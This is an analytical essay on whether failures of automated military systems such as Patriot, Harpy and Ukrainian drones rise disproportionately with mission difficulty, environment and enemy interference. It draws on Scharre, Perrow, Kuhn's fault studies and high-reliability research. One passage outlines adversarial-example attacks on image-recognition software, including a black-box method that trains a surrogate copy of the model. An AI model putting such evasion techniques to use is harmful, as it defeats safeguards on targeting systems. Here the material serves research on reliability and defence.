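# How failures of automated military systems grow with task and environmental complexity

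## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Many analysts hold that automated military systems fail disproportionately often when the task is complex, the surroundings are difficult and an enemy is interfering. If they are right, a system's good record in easy conditions is a poor guide to how it will perform in hard ones. An automated system is a machine or program that, once activated, performs all or part of a task without further human input. It may run on fixed rules or on machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from example data. Examples are a gun that shoots down incoming missiles on its own and a program that picks out vehicles in drone video.

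Some versions of the claim are stronger than others. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) makes a mild one, that rule-based automation can often improve reliability in predictable settings but often performs poorly in novel ones. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) expects reliability problems to be worse in combat because Waymo's robotaxis still need remote human operators to get through difficult scenarios in familiar territory. Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told* reports that legal and software experts told a House of Lords committee that AI cannot tell apart the complex contextual factors of combat and will likely never be able to. Failure rates could not confirm that AI will never be able to do this, so the weaker versions are the ones worth testing.

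Even those bundle four statements, any of which could be false while the others hold:

- Failures become more frequent as task complexity rises, meaning the number of steps, decisions, constraints and partners in a mission.
- Failures become more frequent as environmental complexity rises, meaning how hard terrain, weather, clutter and interference make it to sense, move and communicate.
- The rise is steeper in a contested environment, where an opponent tries to jam, deceive, hack or destroy the system.
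- The rise gets flatter as operating experience builds up and people find and fix faults.

Evidence about one kind of complexity is easily mistaken for evidence about another. A sentry gun in a ruined street has a simple task in hard surroundings, while a missile crossing open sea to a precise rendezvous with five others has a hard task in simple surroundings. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives an example that concerns only surroundings, in which developers train a weapon on many kinds of terrain but validate it only in temperate Europe, and it then underperforms in the tropics.

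The statement about opponents is true only if their actions, such as jamming, add more failures on hard missions than on easy ones. Statisticians call this an interaction effect. If jamming adds five failures per hundred missions at every level of difficulty, it does harm, but failures rise from easy to hard missions exactly as steeply as before, so the statement is false.

Something similar goes for experience. The US Air Force's Global Hawk, Predator and Reaper drones all had high mishap rates when they entered service, and Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018) describes a downward trend in the rate of their serious mishaps. This fall in the overall rate doesn't show whether the ratio between the rates for hard and easy missions has changed.

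The machine's own complexity is distinct from that of its task and environment. Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" concerns this kind of complexity, and attributes such accidents to unforeseen interactions inside complex systems. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, explains why it is hard to separate from the other two. Difficult tasks and varied surroundings call for more sophisticated machines, which can handle more situations but are harder for their operators to predict. So when a complex machine fails on a complex mission, the mission's complexity may not be the cause.

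### The systems and how people control them

SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) covers air defence systems, active protection systems (which defend a vehicle against incoming projectiles), robotic sentry weapons, guided munitions and loitering weapons (which circle over an area until they find a target). Air defence systems are among the oldest of these. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, names the Goalkeeper and Phalanx guns and notes that such weapons sit in a static position, which limits the area they act in and lets the operator understand the context. This helps safety but makes the claim harder to test, because some of the longest service records come from systems whose surroundings varied least.

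Drones have only recently been used in such large numbers. Russia and Ukraine each build millions of unmanned systems a year, and Steckler reports that most are first-person-view drones. A pilot steers these through an onboard camera, so the pilot's skill limits their performance. If jamming cuts the link, some can now continue toward a target the pilot has chosen. This group also includes drone boats. The AI Incident Database (2026) records a June 2025 accident involving a US Navy drone boat, in which the captain of a support boat was thrown into the water. Software failures and human error reportedly caused the accident.

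Other automated systems don't fire weapons. Target-recognition software labels objects in images, and decision-support software sorts intelligence and proposes targets. The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Steckler cites an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that computer vision increased targeting from fewer than 100 processes a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's language model Claude increased it to 5,000. Failures in such software are hard for outsiders to verify. For example, the AI Incident Database's *United States Military* listing includes an unconfirmed report that a chatbot mistook a Chinese ship's cargo for parts of a nuclear programme.

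People control these machines in three ways, which Scharre sets out:

- Semi-autonomous: the machine stops and waits for human approval. A drone that finds a radar, radios the picture to a controller and holds fire until the controller agrees would work this way.
- Supervised autonomous: the machine acts unless a human stops it. Phalanx can fire on an incoming missile by itself while a crew member watches, able to halt it.
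- Fully autonomous: the machine acts and nobody can step in. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, searches for radars and dives into the one it finds, and its operators may have no way to recall it.

The mode doesn't reliably indicate how sophisticated the machine is. An old naval mine, for example, is fully autonomous but very simple. Human approval doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In 2003, Patriot air defence units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, and CNAS's *Patriot Wars* attributes these shootdowns to a mix of human and machine failures.

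According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), the most commonly cited official definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, which excludes Maven and most drones in Ukraine. The claim about failure includes these systems, so the wider term "automated system" fits it better.

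### Failure, exposure and rate

Scharre defines failure as a loss of effective control, meaning the system no longer behaves as its operator intended, whether or not it causes harm. A loitering munition that misses every radar and falls into the sea has failed, even if it hurts nobody.

Software engineers often use a narrower test, whether the code met its written requirements. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) illustrates the difference with the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. In its report, the Navy blamed the crew and said the software had performed flawlessly, which was true in the sense that it had met its requirements. Later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software, so the collision counts as a software failure under the broader definition but not under the narrower one.

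A count of failures means little without exposure, which is the number of chances to fail, such as missions, engagements, flight hours or aircraft tracked. The failure rate is failures divided by exposure. For example, a hypothetical drone fails on 4 of 200 missions over open desert and 2 of 20 over a city. It fails fewer times over the city, but its failure rate there is five times as high, at 10% compared with 2%.

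But 20 missions is too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the data by a method that, over many repetitions, would include the true rate at least 95% of the time. The interval is about 0.5% to 5% for the desert and about 1% to 32% for the city. If the true rate were the same in both places, chance alone would put two or more of the six failures in the city about one time in eleven. The fivefold difference might be real, but we can't establish that from these numbers.

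Both problems occur in real data. Lists of AI incidents have no denominator. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) warns against inferring the probability of an incident from them, because nobody knows how many systems are in use and some incidents go unreported. Military aircraft have recorded flight hours, but the totals can differ greatly. In *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018) object to comparing an aircraft with about 140,000 flight hours to one with more than 4 million. They instead compare the Reaper's early record with the early records of several crewed aircraft.

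The claim compares a machine in hard conditions with the same machine in easy ones, rather than machines with people. Steckler cites a March 2025 CSIS report that put the share of drones reaching their target in Ukraine at roughly 10–20% without AI-assisted navigation and around 70–80% with it. This is strong evidence that automation is valuable under jamming, but it doesn't show whether the AI-assisted drones fail more, or disproportionately more, as the jamming gets heavier.

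### How often a system fails and how much damage it does

All four statements concern how often failures happen. Much of the worry about autonomous weapons concerns how much damage failures do, and either can change without the other. Scharre illustrates this with anti-radar weapons that all use the same seeker, which has the same fault in each: it mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. His examples are the HARM (a homing missile) and the Harpy, which exist, and two versions of a hypothetical drone.

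| Weapon | Who chooses the target | Room to search | Wrong targets it can hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM homing missile | A human, before each launch | About 4.5 minutes of flight, narrow field of view | One, after which the operator can stop firing |
| Harpy loitering munition | The machine, within an area a human picks | More than 2.5 hours over a wide area | One per munition, including those already in the air |
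| Semi-autonomous armed drone | A human approves each strike | Wide search, but each missile goes only to the approved target | One stray missile, after which the controller can halt the rest |
| Fully autonomous armed drone | The machine | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours and thousands of miles | As many as it has missiles |

The fault is the same in every row, but the damage potential changes. This is Scharre's term for the harm a failing system can do before a human corrects it, and it depends on the warhead, the delay before correction, the speed of engagements, the ammunition on board and the distance the weapon can cover. Copies of a weapon also share its software, so one flaw can disable or misdirect a whole fleet at once. This is called a common-mode failure, and it is very unlikely among soldiers, because thousands of people rarely make exactly the same mistake at the same time.

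The comparison also depends on whether failures are counted per launch or per minute of searching. The Harpy can search for over 30 times as long as the HARM flies, so even if their seekers are equally bad, each Harpy launch has many more chances to meet a wrong target. The Harpy will therefore probably look less reliable per launch, though the two might look alike per minute of searching.

Scharre's argument only weakly supports the claim that failures multiply with difficulty. He argues that potential interactions multiply as systems and their surroundings grow more complex, which makes exhaustive testing impossible. But his main conclusion would hold even if autonomous weapons failed less often than human-controlled ones, because a rare failure across a whole fleet could still be catastrophic.

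### Who needs the answer

The first people who need to know how failures grow with difficulty are commanders, because they choose where to send the system. If failures rise steeply past some level of difficulty, a commander who knows that level can keep the system below it. People remain legally exposed when they rely on a machine. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* notes that trusting a machine does not free soldiers from the duty to avoid unintentional harm. Military lawyers therefore want to know how a weapon behaves in the places where soldiers will use it.

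Whether failures rise smoothly or jump as difficulty increases matters to testers as much as how far they rise. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) says that testers may be unable to test every foreseeable use, condition and rare scenario. They can test a few conditions and extrapolate if failures rise smoothly, but extrapolation is dangerous if failures jump. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) describes AI that does extremely well on data like its training set and falters in new environments. A buyer who has seen such a system run only on familiar data faces the same problem and will overpay.

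Arms-control negotiators have a different use for the relation between conditions and failure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) considers a weapon that causes an unintended catastrophe. The state that owns the weapon then has to explain what happened and promise that it won't recur, and trust between states erodes if it can do neither. Knowing the relation would help the state do both.

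### Has anyone tested it?

No one appears to have tested the claim directly. A direct test would apply one definition of failure to several military systems, record exposure, score each mission for difficulty and opposition, and check whether the failure rate rises as the four statements require. Eight searches of the open web and of preprints found no published study that does this. The searches were not exhaustive, and defence ministries may well hold classified results.

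Pieces of such a test exist. ALFUS, a framework for grading unmanned systems, rates mission and environmental complexity. Carlson and Murphy (2005), in *How UGVs physically fail in the field*, covered a range of systems by pooling 10 studies of 15 models of ground robot in rescue or military use. *REBAR* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of difficulty, though with only one military agent in a simulator, which it ran through 215 configurations across 12 levels of ethical difficulty. The agent accomplished its mission at a high rate but failed at reasoning about how its actions would affect bystanders, a failure that scoring only the mission would have missed. The main result of *Canonical instabilities of autonomous weapons under fog-of-war constraints* is a mathematical argument, unsupported by trials, that fully autonomous weapons without enough information about their surroundings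 suddenly collapse into a state where every possible target is an enemy.

Ding's study comes closest to a comparison across real military systems, but it addresses a different question. He traced the causes of three accidents (the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the Patriot shootdowns and the McCain collision) and compared them with the software that helped run the 2021 Kabul airlift. In each case he asked which of three explanations fitted: the complexity of the system, the habits of the organisation running it, or the way the military had bought and developed the software. He favours the last explanation. Where contractors wrote software in a fixed sequence and operators saw it only near the end, confusing displays and hidden faults were still there when it entered service. He finds lower risk in Kabul, where developers worked in short cycles with users.

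Four cases with no exposure figures cannot yield a failure rate, but they do supply a serious rival explanation. Ding's introductory example is the Patriot battery that failed to stop a Scud missile at Dhahran in 1991, when 28 American soldiers died. The battery was a complex machine in combat against a live enemy, conditions in which the claim predicts failure. But the cause was a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but nobody treated it as urgent because they doubted that crews would leave the computer running that long. A study that scored only the difficulty of the task and environment at Dhahran would count the failure as evidence for the claim, even though a restart might have prevented it.

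## Why failures might grow faster than difficulty, and why they might not

The timing error at Dhahran grew with every hour the Patriot's computer ran, regardless of how hard its task was. Most other causes of failure depend on the mission and its surroundings, but in different ways. Some should make failures rise steadily with difficulty, and some should make them jump suddenly. Others should keep failures flat, or even make automated systems look better as conditions get worse. Researchers could check each of these patterns against failure records.

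### More steps

A mission with more steps has more chances to go wrong. Suppose it succeeds only if all of its n steps succeed, each step succeeds with probability p, and the outcome of one step doesn't affect the others. The chance that the whole mission succeeds is then:

P(success) = pⁿ

If each step works 98% of the time, a 10-step mission succeeds 82% of the time and a 50-step mission only 36%. A machine that looks very reliable in single-step tests would fail on nearly two-thirds of 50-step missions.

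The failure rate rises more slowly than the number of steps. Going from 10 steps to 50 multiplies the steps by five and the failure rate by about three and a half, from 18% to 64%. The curve has to flatten eventually because no failure rate can exceed 100%. But for the same missions, the number of failures per success rises nearly eightfold, from 0.22 to 1.75. Whether failures grow faster than difficulty therefore depends on which measure is used.

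The formula also shows how a difficult environment can raise the failure rate more on long missions than on short ones, without causing any new kind of failure. Suppose bad weather cuts the success rate per step from 98% to 95%. The failure rate then rises by 3 percentage points for a one-step mission (from 2% to 5%) and by 22 points for a 10-step mission (from 18% to 40%).

Real missions can depart from the formula in two ways, both of which usually raise the success rate. First, a machine may detect that a step has failed and try again. With one retry that has the same chance of success, each step works 99.96% of the time and 98% of 50-step missions succeed. Second, failures may cluster. A badly calibrated sensor can spoil many steps of one mission without affecting other missions, so more missions succeed than the formula implies. Researchers sometimes also assume a constant chance of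 failure when they model AI agents on long computer tasks, and the same caution applies there.

### Combinations of conditions

Failures could grow faster than difficulty if they came from combinations of parts or conditions. A system with n parts has n(n−1)/2 pairs of parts, so 10 parts make 45 pairs and 20 parts make 190. Bad conditions such as dust, darkness, jamming and a low battery combine in the same way. If each pair of bad conditions had a 1% chance of causing a failure, a mission with five bad conditions would have 10 pairs and fail about 10% of the time. A mission with ten would have 45 pairs and fail about 36% of the time, so doubling the number of bad conditions would almost quadruple the failure rate.

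That matters only if real failures need combinations of conditions, and most of the software failures that researchers have examined did not. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system for handling scientific data to find how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. If a microwave oven fails only when set to high power and to 20 minutes, for example, the number is two. In the NASA system, 67% of failures needed only one condition, 93% needed one or two, and 98% needed three or fewer (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010, *Practical Combinatorial Testing*).

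Other software showed a similar pattern. In 109 recalls of medical devices, only three faults needed more than two conditions to trigger them, and none needed more than four. No failure in the Mozilla browser or the Apache web server needed more than six. If most faults need only one condition, each extra condition adds its own faults and the total rises roughly linearly. Faults that need two conditions make the total rise faster, but by less than the number of possible pairs would suggest.

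Kuhn and colleagues found that failures in the two groups of products already in service took fewer conditions to trigger than those in the NASA project, which was still in development. They had expected the opposite, because testers find the simple faults first, so the faults that survive into service should be the ones that need rare combinations of conditions. They also mention the USS Yorktown, a warship whose network crashed because of a single zero in a database field.

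These results make Scharre's point about exhaustive testing less worrying, at least for some software. A device with 20 inputs and 10 possible values for each has 10²⁰ combinations, too many to test. But about 20,000 tests can cover every combination of values for any four inputs, and Kuhn and colleagues found few failures that involved more than four.

The method works less well when the order and timing of events matter, as they do in most weapons. The review's closest case to a military robot is an experimental program that planned operations on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe without human help. Testing all pairs of inputs found more than 80% of two classes of fault in the planning software, but only about half of the faults in its engine and interfaces. The Mars Pathfinder failure also followed a complicated series of events, which a list of simultaneous conditions would not capture.

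If some failures occur only under particular combinations of inputs, a sudden expansion in use should also produce a burst of failures. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe software components that run for months without trouble and then fail when usage jumps, because new users enter combinations that nobody had entered before. A weapon that had seen only occasional use could start failing for the same reason in the first weeks of a war. Failures would increase even if no mission were harder than the earlier ones.

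### Unfamiliar conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested on and those it encounters in use. *Grand Challenges in Resilience* (Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) describes how this could happen to a rescue robot in a city under attack. The robot's software has learned the positions of roads, buildings and underground passages. As the fighting destroys buildings and people put up barriers, more of that knowledge becomes wrong. The robot also has to judge whether damaged structures will hold, and its radio links may not work.

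Under distribution shift, the failure rate should be low in familiar conditions and jump where conditions become unfamiliar. But unfamiliar conditions aren't necessarily more difficult. The first Ariane 5 rocket failed because it flew with a higher horizontal velocity than Ariane 4, which caused a numerical conversion in its software to fail. The higher velocity didn't make the task especially complicated. Conversely, a drone trained for years in snowstorms may fail less often in them than on a calm day in a desert.

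An analyst could separate the effects of difficulty and unfamiliarity by grouping missions by how closely they resemble the training or test conditions. If hard and easy missions fail equally often within each group, unfamiliarity rather than difficulty explains the failures. This analysis requires access to the training data or the test records, which outsiders rarely have.

### An opponent who looks for weak spots

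Weather doesn't search for the conditions in which a machine fails, but an enemy does. Suppose a system fails in 1% of possible conditions. If conditions arise at random, it fails on about one mission in a hundred. An opponent who can try 100 independent conditions will find at least one that works with probability:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If he can recreate that condition whenever he likes, the original 1% tells a commander almost nothing about the next battle.

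The calculation also shows when an opponent makes failures rise more steeply with difficulty. Suppose weak spots cover 0.1% of conditions on easy missions and 1% on hard ones. Without an opponent, the failure rates differ by less than one percentage point. An opponent who gets 100 tries at each kind of mission has a 10% chance of finding a weak spot on the easy missions and a 63% chance on the hard ones. But if weak spots already cover 10% of conditions, the opponent is almost certain to find one, and a harder mission can barely raise that chance. So an opponent should steepen the rise in failures most for systems that are otherwise quite reliable.

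Independence between attempts is a strong assumption, because a hundred slightly different decoys might all fail for the same reason and so count as little more than one try. The opponent also needs to see the result of each attempt, which is difficult if the drone he is trying to fool has flown out of sight.

An attacker may not need to search for a system's errors on the battlefield. Image-recognition software is vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make it give a wrong output. One standard method shifts every pixel by a small amount in whichever direction increases the model's error. Bagchi and colleagues describe an attack that works without access to the model's internals or training data. The attacker feeds made-up inputs to the target model, trains a copy on its outputs, and looks for inputs that fool the copy. Those inputs often fool the original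 too. Other researchers have designed altered objects that still fool the software when distance, viewing angle and brightness change.

This should appear in the records as runs of failures, which an average over the whole war would hide. A system does well until the enemy finds a trick that defeats it, then fails repeatedly until engineers fix the fault.

### Operators who trust the machine too much

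Many automated systems have a person who is supposed to catch their mistakes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a user's tendency to rely too much on an automated system. The user may do nothing because the machine gave no warning, or may follow a wrong instruction. Automation bias is also a concern in decisions to go to war, where *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (Australian National University, 2025) lists it as one of four complications of using AI.

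Failures could rise very quickly as tasks get harder, because the machine can make more errors while its operator catches a smaller share of them. Suppose that in easy cases the machine errs 1% of the time and the operator catches 90% of the errors, so 0.1% of cases go wrong. In hard cases the machine errs 10% of the time, and the operator, who is busy and no longer sure what a correct answer looks like, catches only half of the errors, so 5% of cases go wrong. The system's failure rate has risen fiftyfold, although the machine's error rate has risen only tenfold.

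The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show two ways a human check can fail. In the first, the software misidentified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile, the system for identifying friendly aircraft failed, and the operator approved the shot. Army investigators later criticised a culture of trusting the system without question. In the second, the operator lost track of how the battery was set. According to Scharre, a false missile track appeared, probably because of electromagnetic interference, and the operator brought the battery to "ready" in preparation. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired. Investigators never established why the missile hit an F-18.

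Good performance can make this problem worse. Kahn and colleagues list the Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War among the reasons its crews trusted it, along with training based on rote drills. Automation also gives people less practice. Bellotti (2021), in *Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together*, notes that people learn to handle hard cases by working through many simple ones, which are the cases organisations automate first. When ice disrupted the speed readings on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot switched off and the pilots, who rarely had to fly by hand in such conditions, stalled the aircraft.

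Still, over-trust doesn't always rise with difficulty. Kahn and colleagues say that stress, workload and time pressure can increase or reduce it. An operator who knows conditions are bad may watch the screen more carefully. Distrust can also be deadly. The US Navy trained the crews of its Aegis air defence system to rely on their own judgment, and in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes reported that an Iranian airliner was descending when Aegis correctly showed it climbing. The crew shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

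### Shared faults and machines that react to each other

Common-mode failures cluster failures in time without necessarily changing their average number. Suppose each of 100 drones has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, an average of one fails per day, and ten or more fail on the same day less than once in ten million days. If they instead share a fault that some condition triggers on one day in a hundred, the average is still one per day, but all 100 fail on the same day. A month-long trial of drones with this shared fault would probably find no failures.

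High reliability can encourage this kind of failure. Bellotti, who worked for a defence software company, gives the example of computer clocks, which fail so rarely that programmers don't build backups for them. When one does fail, everything that depends on it is at risk. Google deliberately caused errors in some of its internal services because its engineers had begun to design other software as if those services could never fail. Bellotti argues that automation can make failures both rarer and more serious. That would support the worry that failures become more damaging, but contradict the claim that they become more frequent.

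Opposing automated systems can also trigger each other. The usual example is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. US regulators concluded that an automated program started the crash by completing a large sale in 20 minutes instead of the usual several hours. High-frequency trading programs reacted to the sale and to each other, and prices fell.

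Others have disputed that explanation. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market, and an official at one of the regulators said the trader was at least partly responsible for the conditions that led to the crash. Scharre concludes that several factors probably combined, and that automated trading at least made the crash worse. Regulators have since added circuit breakers that halt trading when a price drops too quickly, but Scharre points out that nobody can halt a war in this way.

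The flash crash is good evidence that machines built by competitors can interact badly before people have time to react, but much weaker evidence about how often this would happen in war or whether it would happen more on difficult missions. The number of possible pairings does grow quickly as forces get larger. If 10 machines face 10 others, there are 100 possible pairings, and if 20 face 20, there are 400. If a few of those pairings are unstable, large deployments should occasionally fail suddenly in ways that no test of one side's machines would have revealed.

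### Perrow's theory and the reply to it

Perrow's theory of normal accidents combines several of these ideas. In his theory, such accidents require both unforeseen interactions and tight coupling, meaning one part's failure reaches the next before anyone can intervene. His best-known example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it. The reactor shut itself down, but the core continued to produce heat. A relief valve then opened as designed but stuck open, and its indicator light failed as well.

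All of this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one. Each fault was simple and preventable, but nobody had foreseen the combination. Perrow concluded that such systems, even when run carefully, will inevitably have accidents over a long enough period.

Scharre extends the theory to war. Unlike a nuclear plant, a weapon has an enemy who wants it to fail. The enemy can hack it, feed it false data or exploit its predictable habits. The enemy also hides information and forces quick decisions, which removes the slack that lets people recover from a fault. Scharre's example is from 1983, when a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for five American missile launches. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a real attack would involve more missiles and reported a malfunction.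 Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide on a response, and little reason to believe Washington if they had called to check.

This is a reason to expect the interaction effect in the claim. Operators need time to understand what has gone wrong with a complex machine, so time pressure does more harm there than with a simple machine, where it does little because there isn't much to work out.

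But Perrow's theory explains much more about whether accidents will happen than about how often. A clean record doesn't refute it, because an accident could still happen later. Data can, however, test its prediction that complex, tightly coupled systems should have more accidents than simple or loosely coupled ones. Wolf later examined this prediction in a study of refineries.

Another group of researchers studied organisations that ran dangerous, complex technology and seldom failed. La Porte and Consolini (1991), in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, drew on fieldwork at the US air traffic control system, a Californian electricity company with a nuclear plant, and the Navy's aircraft carriers. They found that these organisations were much more reliable than theories of organisations predicted. Researchers in this tradition attribute that reliability to technical expertise, constant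 training, overlapping supervision and close attention to small problems.

The claim that failures grow faster than difficulty is hardest to reconcile with the record of aircraft carriers. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) judged that flight operations at sea had the most extreme conditions and the least stable environment of any activity they had studied. The crews were young, half of the officers left each year, and each ship had to rebuild its organisation about every 18 months. They nevertheless found that the Navy performed very well.

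It is less clear how far this applies to automated weapons. The researchers chose organisations with good records, so their work can't show how many others failed despite similar practices. No enemy was trying to disrupt the flight decks they observed. A carrier's crew can also adapt during an operation, while a loitering munition that nobody can recall is limited to the software it has.

The two theories are compatible if good organisation lowers the failure rate without bringing it to zero. The Patriot and Aegis records fit this view. The machines worked in similar ways, but the Army and Navy trained their crews differently and had different kinds of lethal failure. Ding, writing about how militaries buy software, also argues that the organisation matters more than the machine's complexity. If so, researchers who compare hard missions with easy ones have to check whether the same kind of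 unit carried out both. Otherwise they may attribute the effects of training to difficulty.

### Good data and clear goals

Complexity might also be the wrong thing to measure. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that machine learning has made statistical prediction easier, which makes the good data and clear judgment it depends on more valuable. Prediction here means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank. Judgment means deciding what matters, such as how much risk to civilians is acceptable to destroy the tank. Data and judgment may both be scarce in war.

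In an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they sorted military tasks according to these two factors:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as in targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgments** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

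Automation is risky when a task has a clear goal but sparse data, because the clear goal makes the task easy to automate and the machine then acts on bad predictions. Machines may manage a complex supply network with thousands of deliveries well because years of records exist. Deciding whether one approaching vehicle is hostile is a short task, but the machine may have few relevant examples to learn from.

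The enemy can also move a task from one cell of the table to another. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that if AI gets good at solving a problem, a clever opponent will change the problem. The plentiful data collected last month may then describe behavior the enemy has abandoned.

The argument rests on economic reasoning and historical examples and includes no failure rates. It also predates the addition of language models to military software such as Maven, and the boundaries between the cells may have moved since then. Unlike the claim, the argument predicts that complexity should have little remaining effect on failures when comparing missions with equally good data and equally clear goals.

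### What holds failures down

Engineers and commanders respond to all of these problems, and some of their responses should make failures grow more slowly than difficulty.

Redundancy means having spare parts or spare machines. If a system needs only one of its two sensors and each fails 10% of the time, both fail together only 1% of the time, provided that their failures are independent. If a shared cause accounts for one percentage point of each sensor's 10% failure rate, the chance that both fail rises to about 1.8%. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the tsunami disabled 12 of 13 backup generators. A drone swarm has another kind of redundancy because it doesn't depend on a central controller. However, Bagchi and colleagues warn that when drones coordinate with their neighbours, an attack on one can affect others.

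Redundancy lowers the failure rate but can make it rise faster as conditions worsen. If a mission needs at least five of eight drones to arrive, and each drone independently fails 10% of the time, the mission fails 0.5% of the time. If harder conditions triple the drones' failure rate to 30%, the mission fails 19% of the time, nearly forty times as often. A fleet with plenty of spares should therefore rarely fail until conditions are bad enough to use them up.

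A system designed to degrade gracefully does less when it runs into trouble instead of failing completely. A drone might slow down, switch to another sensor or return home. Software can also check whether an input resembles its training data and refuse to act if it doesn't, although attackers have found ways around some of these checks. Graceful degradation should make failures increase gradually with difficulty instead of suddenly. The measured increase depends on what counts as a failure, because a drone that returns home as its operator intended has behaved correctly but hasn't completed its mission.

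The simplest response is to keep a machine away from conditions it can't handle. For Scharre, half of effective control is being able to predict where a system will fail, because the operator can then use it only where it should work. Armed forces may restrict use this way without a formal rule. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that they are more likely to use AI where stable institutions and procedures already exist.

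If commanders hold a drone back whenever conditions look bad, failures stay rare, but the few hard missions on record will be the ones they expected to go well. The failure rate will then look flat as difficulty rises, even if the drone would have failed often on the missions it never flew. A war can remove this protection quickly, because a commander under attack may have nothing else to send.

Automation can also remove the weakest part of the older system. A remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam, so its failures should rise steeply with jamming. Suppose it fails on 5% of missions without jamming and 70% under heavy jamming, while a self-guided drone fails on 15% with or without jamming. The self-guided drone would then fail more often on easy missions but far less often on hard ones. Ukraine's drones with onboard guidance are the obvious place to look for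 this pattern.

The same reasoning applies to people who are tired or overloaded. Kahn and colleagues accept that automation has made flying safer overall, despite the accidents it has contributed to. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that automation could help nuclear forces deliver orders when communications are poor and give leaders more time to decide in a crisis. In these cases, more automation may be appropriate as conditions get harder, even if the machine itself does somewhat worse.

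### The pattern each mechanism predicts

| Mechanism | Expected failure rate as difficulty rises | What to look for in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in series | Rises with each added step, then flattens towards 100% | A similar failure rate per step on short and long missions |
| Combinations of conditions | Curves upwards at first if pairs matter; close to a straight line if most faults need one condition | Failures when conditions occur together that don't occur under each one alone |
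| Distribution shift | Low in familiar conditions, with a jump at their edge | Failures that follow unfamiliarity more closely than difficulty |
| Opponent who searches | Steeper when weak spots are rare; little change when they are common | Runs of the same failure that end when engineers fix the fault |
| Over-trusting operators | Curves upwards if people catch fewer errors on hard missions | A falling share of machine errors that operators correct |
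| Common-mode failure | The average may not change | Long quiet periods, then many units failing at once |
| Opposing automated systems | Rare, sudden jumps as more systems meet | Rapid chains of reactions that tests of one side didn't produce |
| Good organisation and training | Lower, and possibly flatter | Different failure rates for units with the same machine and similar missions |
| Sparse data or unclear goals | Rises as data get worse or goals less clear, whatever the complexity | Little effect of complexity among missions with equally good data and clear goals |
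| Redundancy | Very low, then a steep climb once the spares run out | Many failures of single parts before the first failed mission |
| Graceful degradation | A gentle slope in place of a jump | More partial results and early returns, fewer total losses |
| Restricted use | Flat, because the hardest missions are missing | Few or no missions in bad conditions, and more failures when commanders relax the limits |
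| Removing a radio link or tired operator | Flat or slowly rising, while the older system's rate climbs | The automated system does worse on easy missions but better on hard ones |

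## Defining failure, difficulty and faster growth

The patterns in the table above are curves of failure rate against difficulty. To draw one, an analyst has to decide what counts as a failure, what to divide the failures by, how to score difficulty and how to measure the rise. Each choice can change the result, even with the same mission records. Analysts should make all four choices before collecting data, because otherwise they can easily settle on the definitions that give the result they expected.

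### What counts as a failure

Suppose an operator sends a drone to find an enemy truck. It could fail for at least six reasons:

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Hardware breakdown | A motor burns out |
| Software fault | The navigation program crashes |
| Wrong perception | The drone labels a bus as the truck |
| Wrong decision | The drone recognises the truck, then follows it into an area the operator had ruled out |
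| Operator error | The operator enters the wrong search area |
| Defeat by the enemy | The enemy jams the drone, deceives it or shoots it down |

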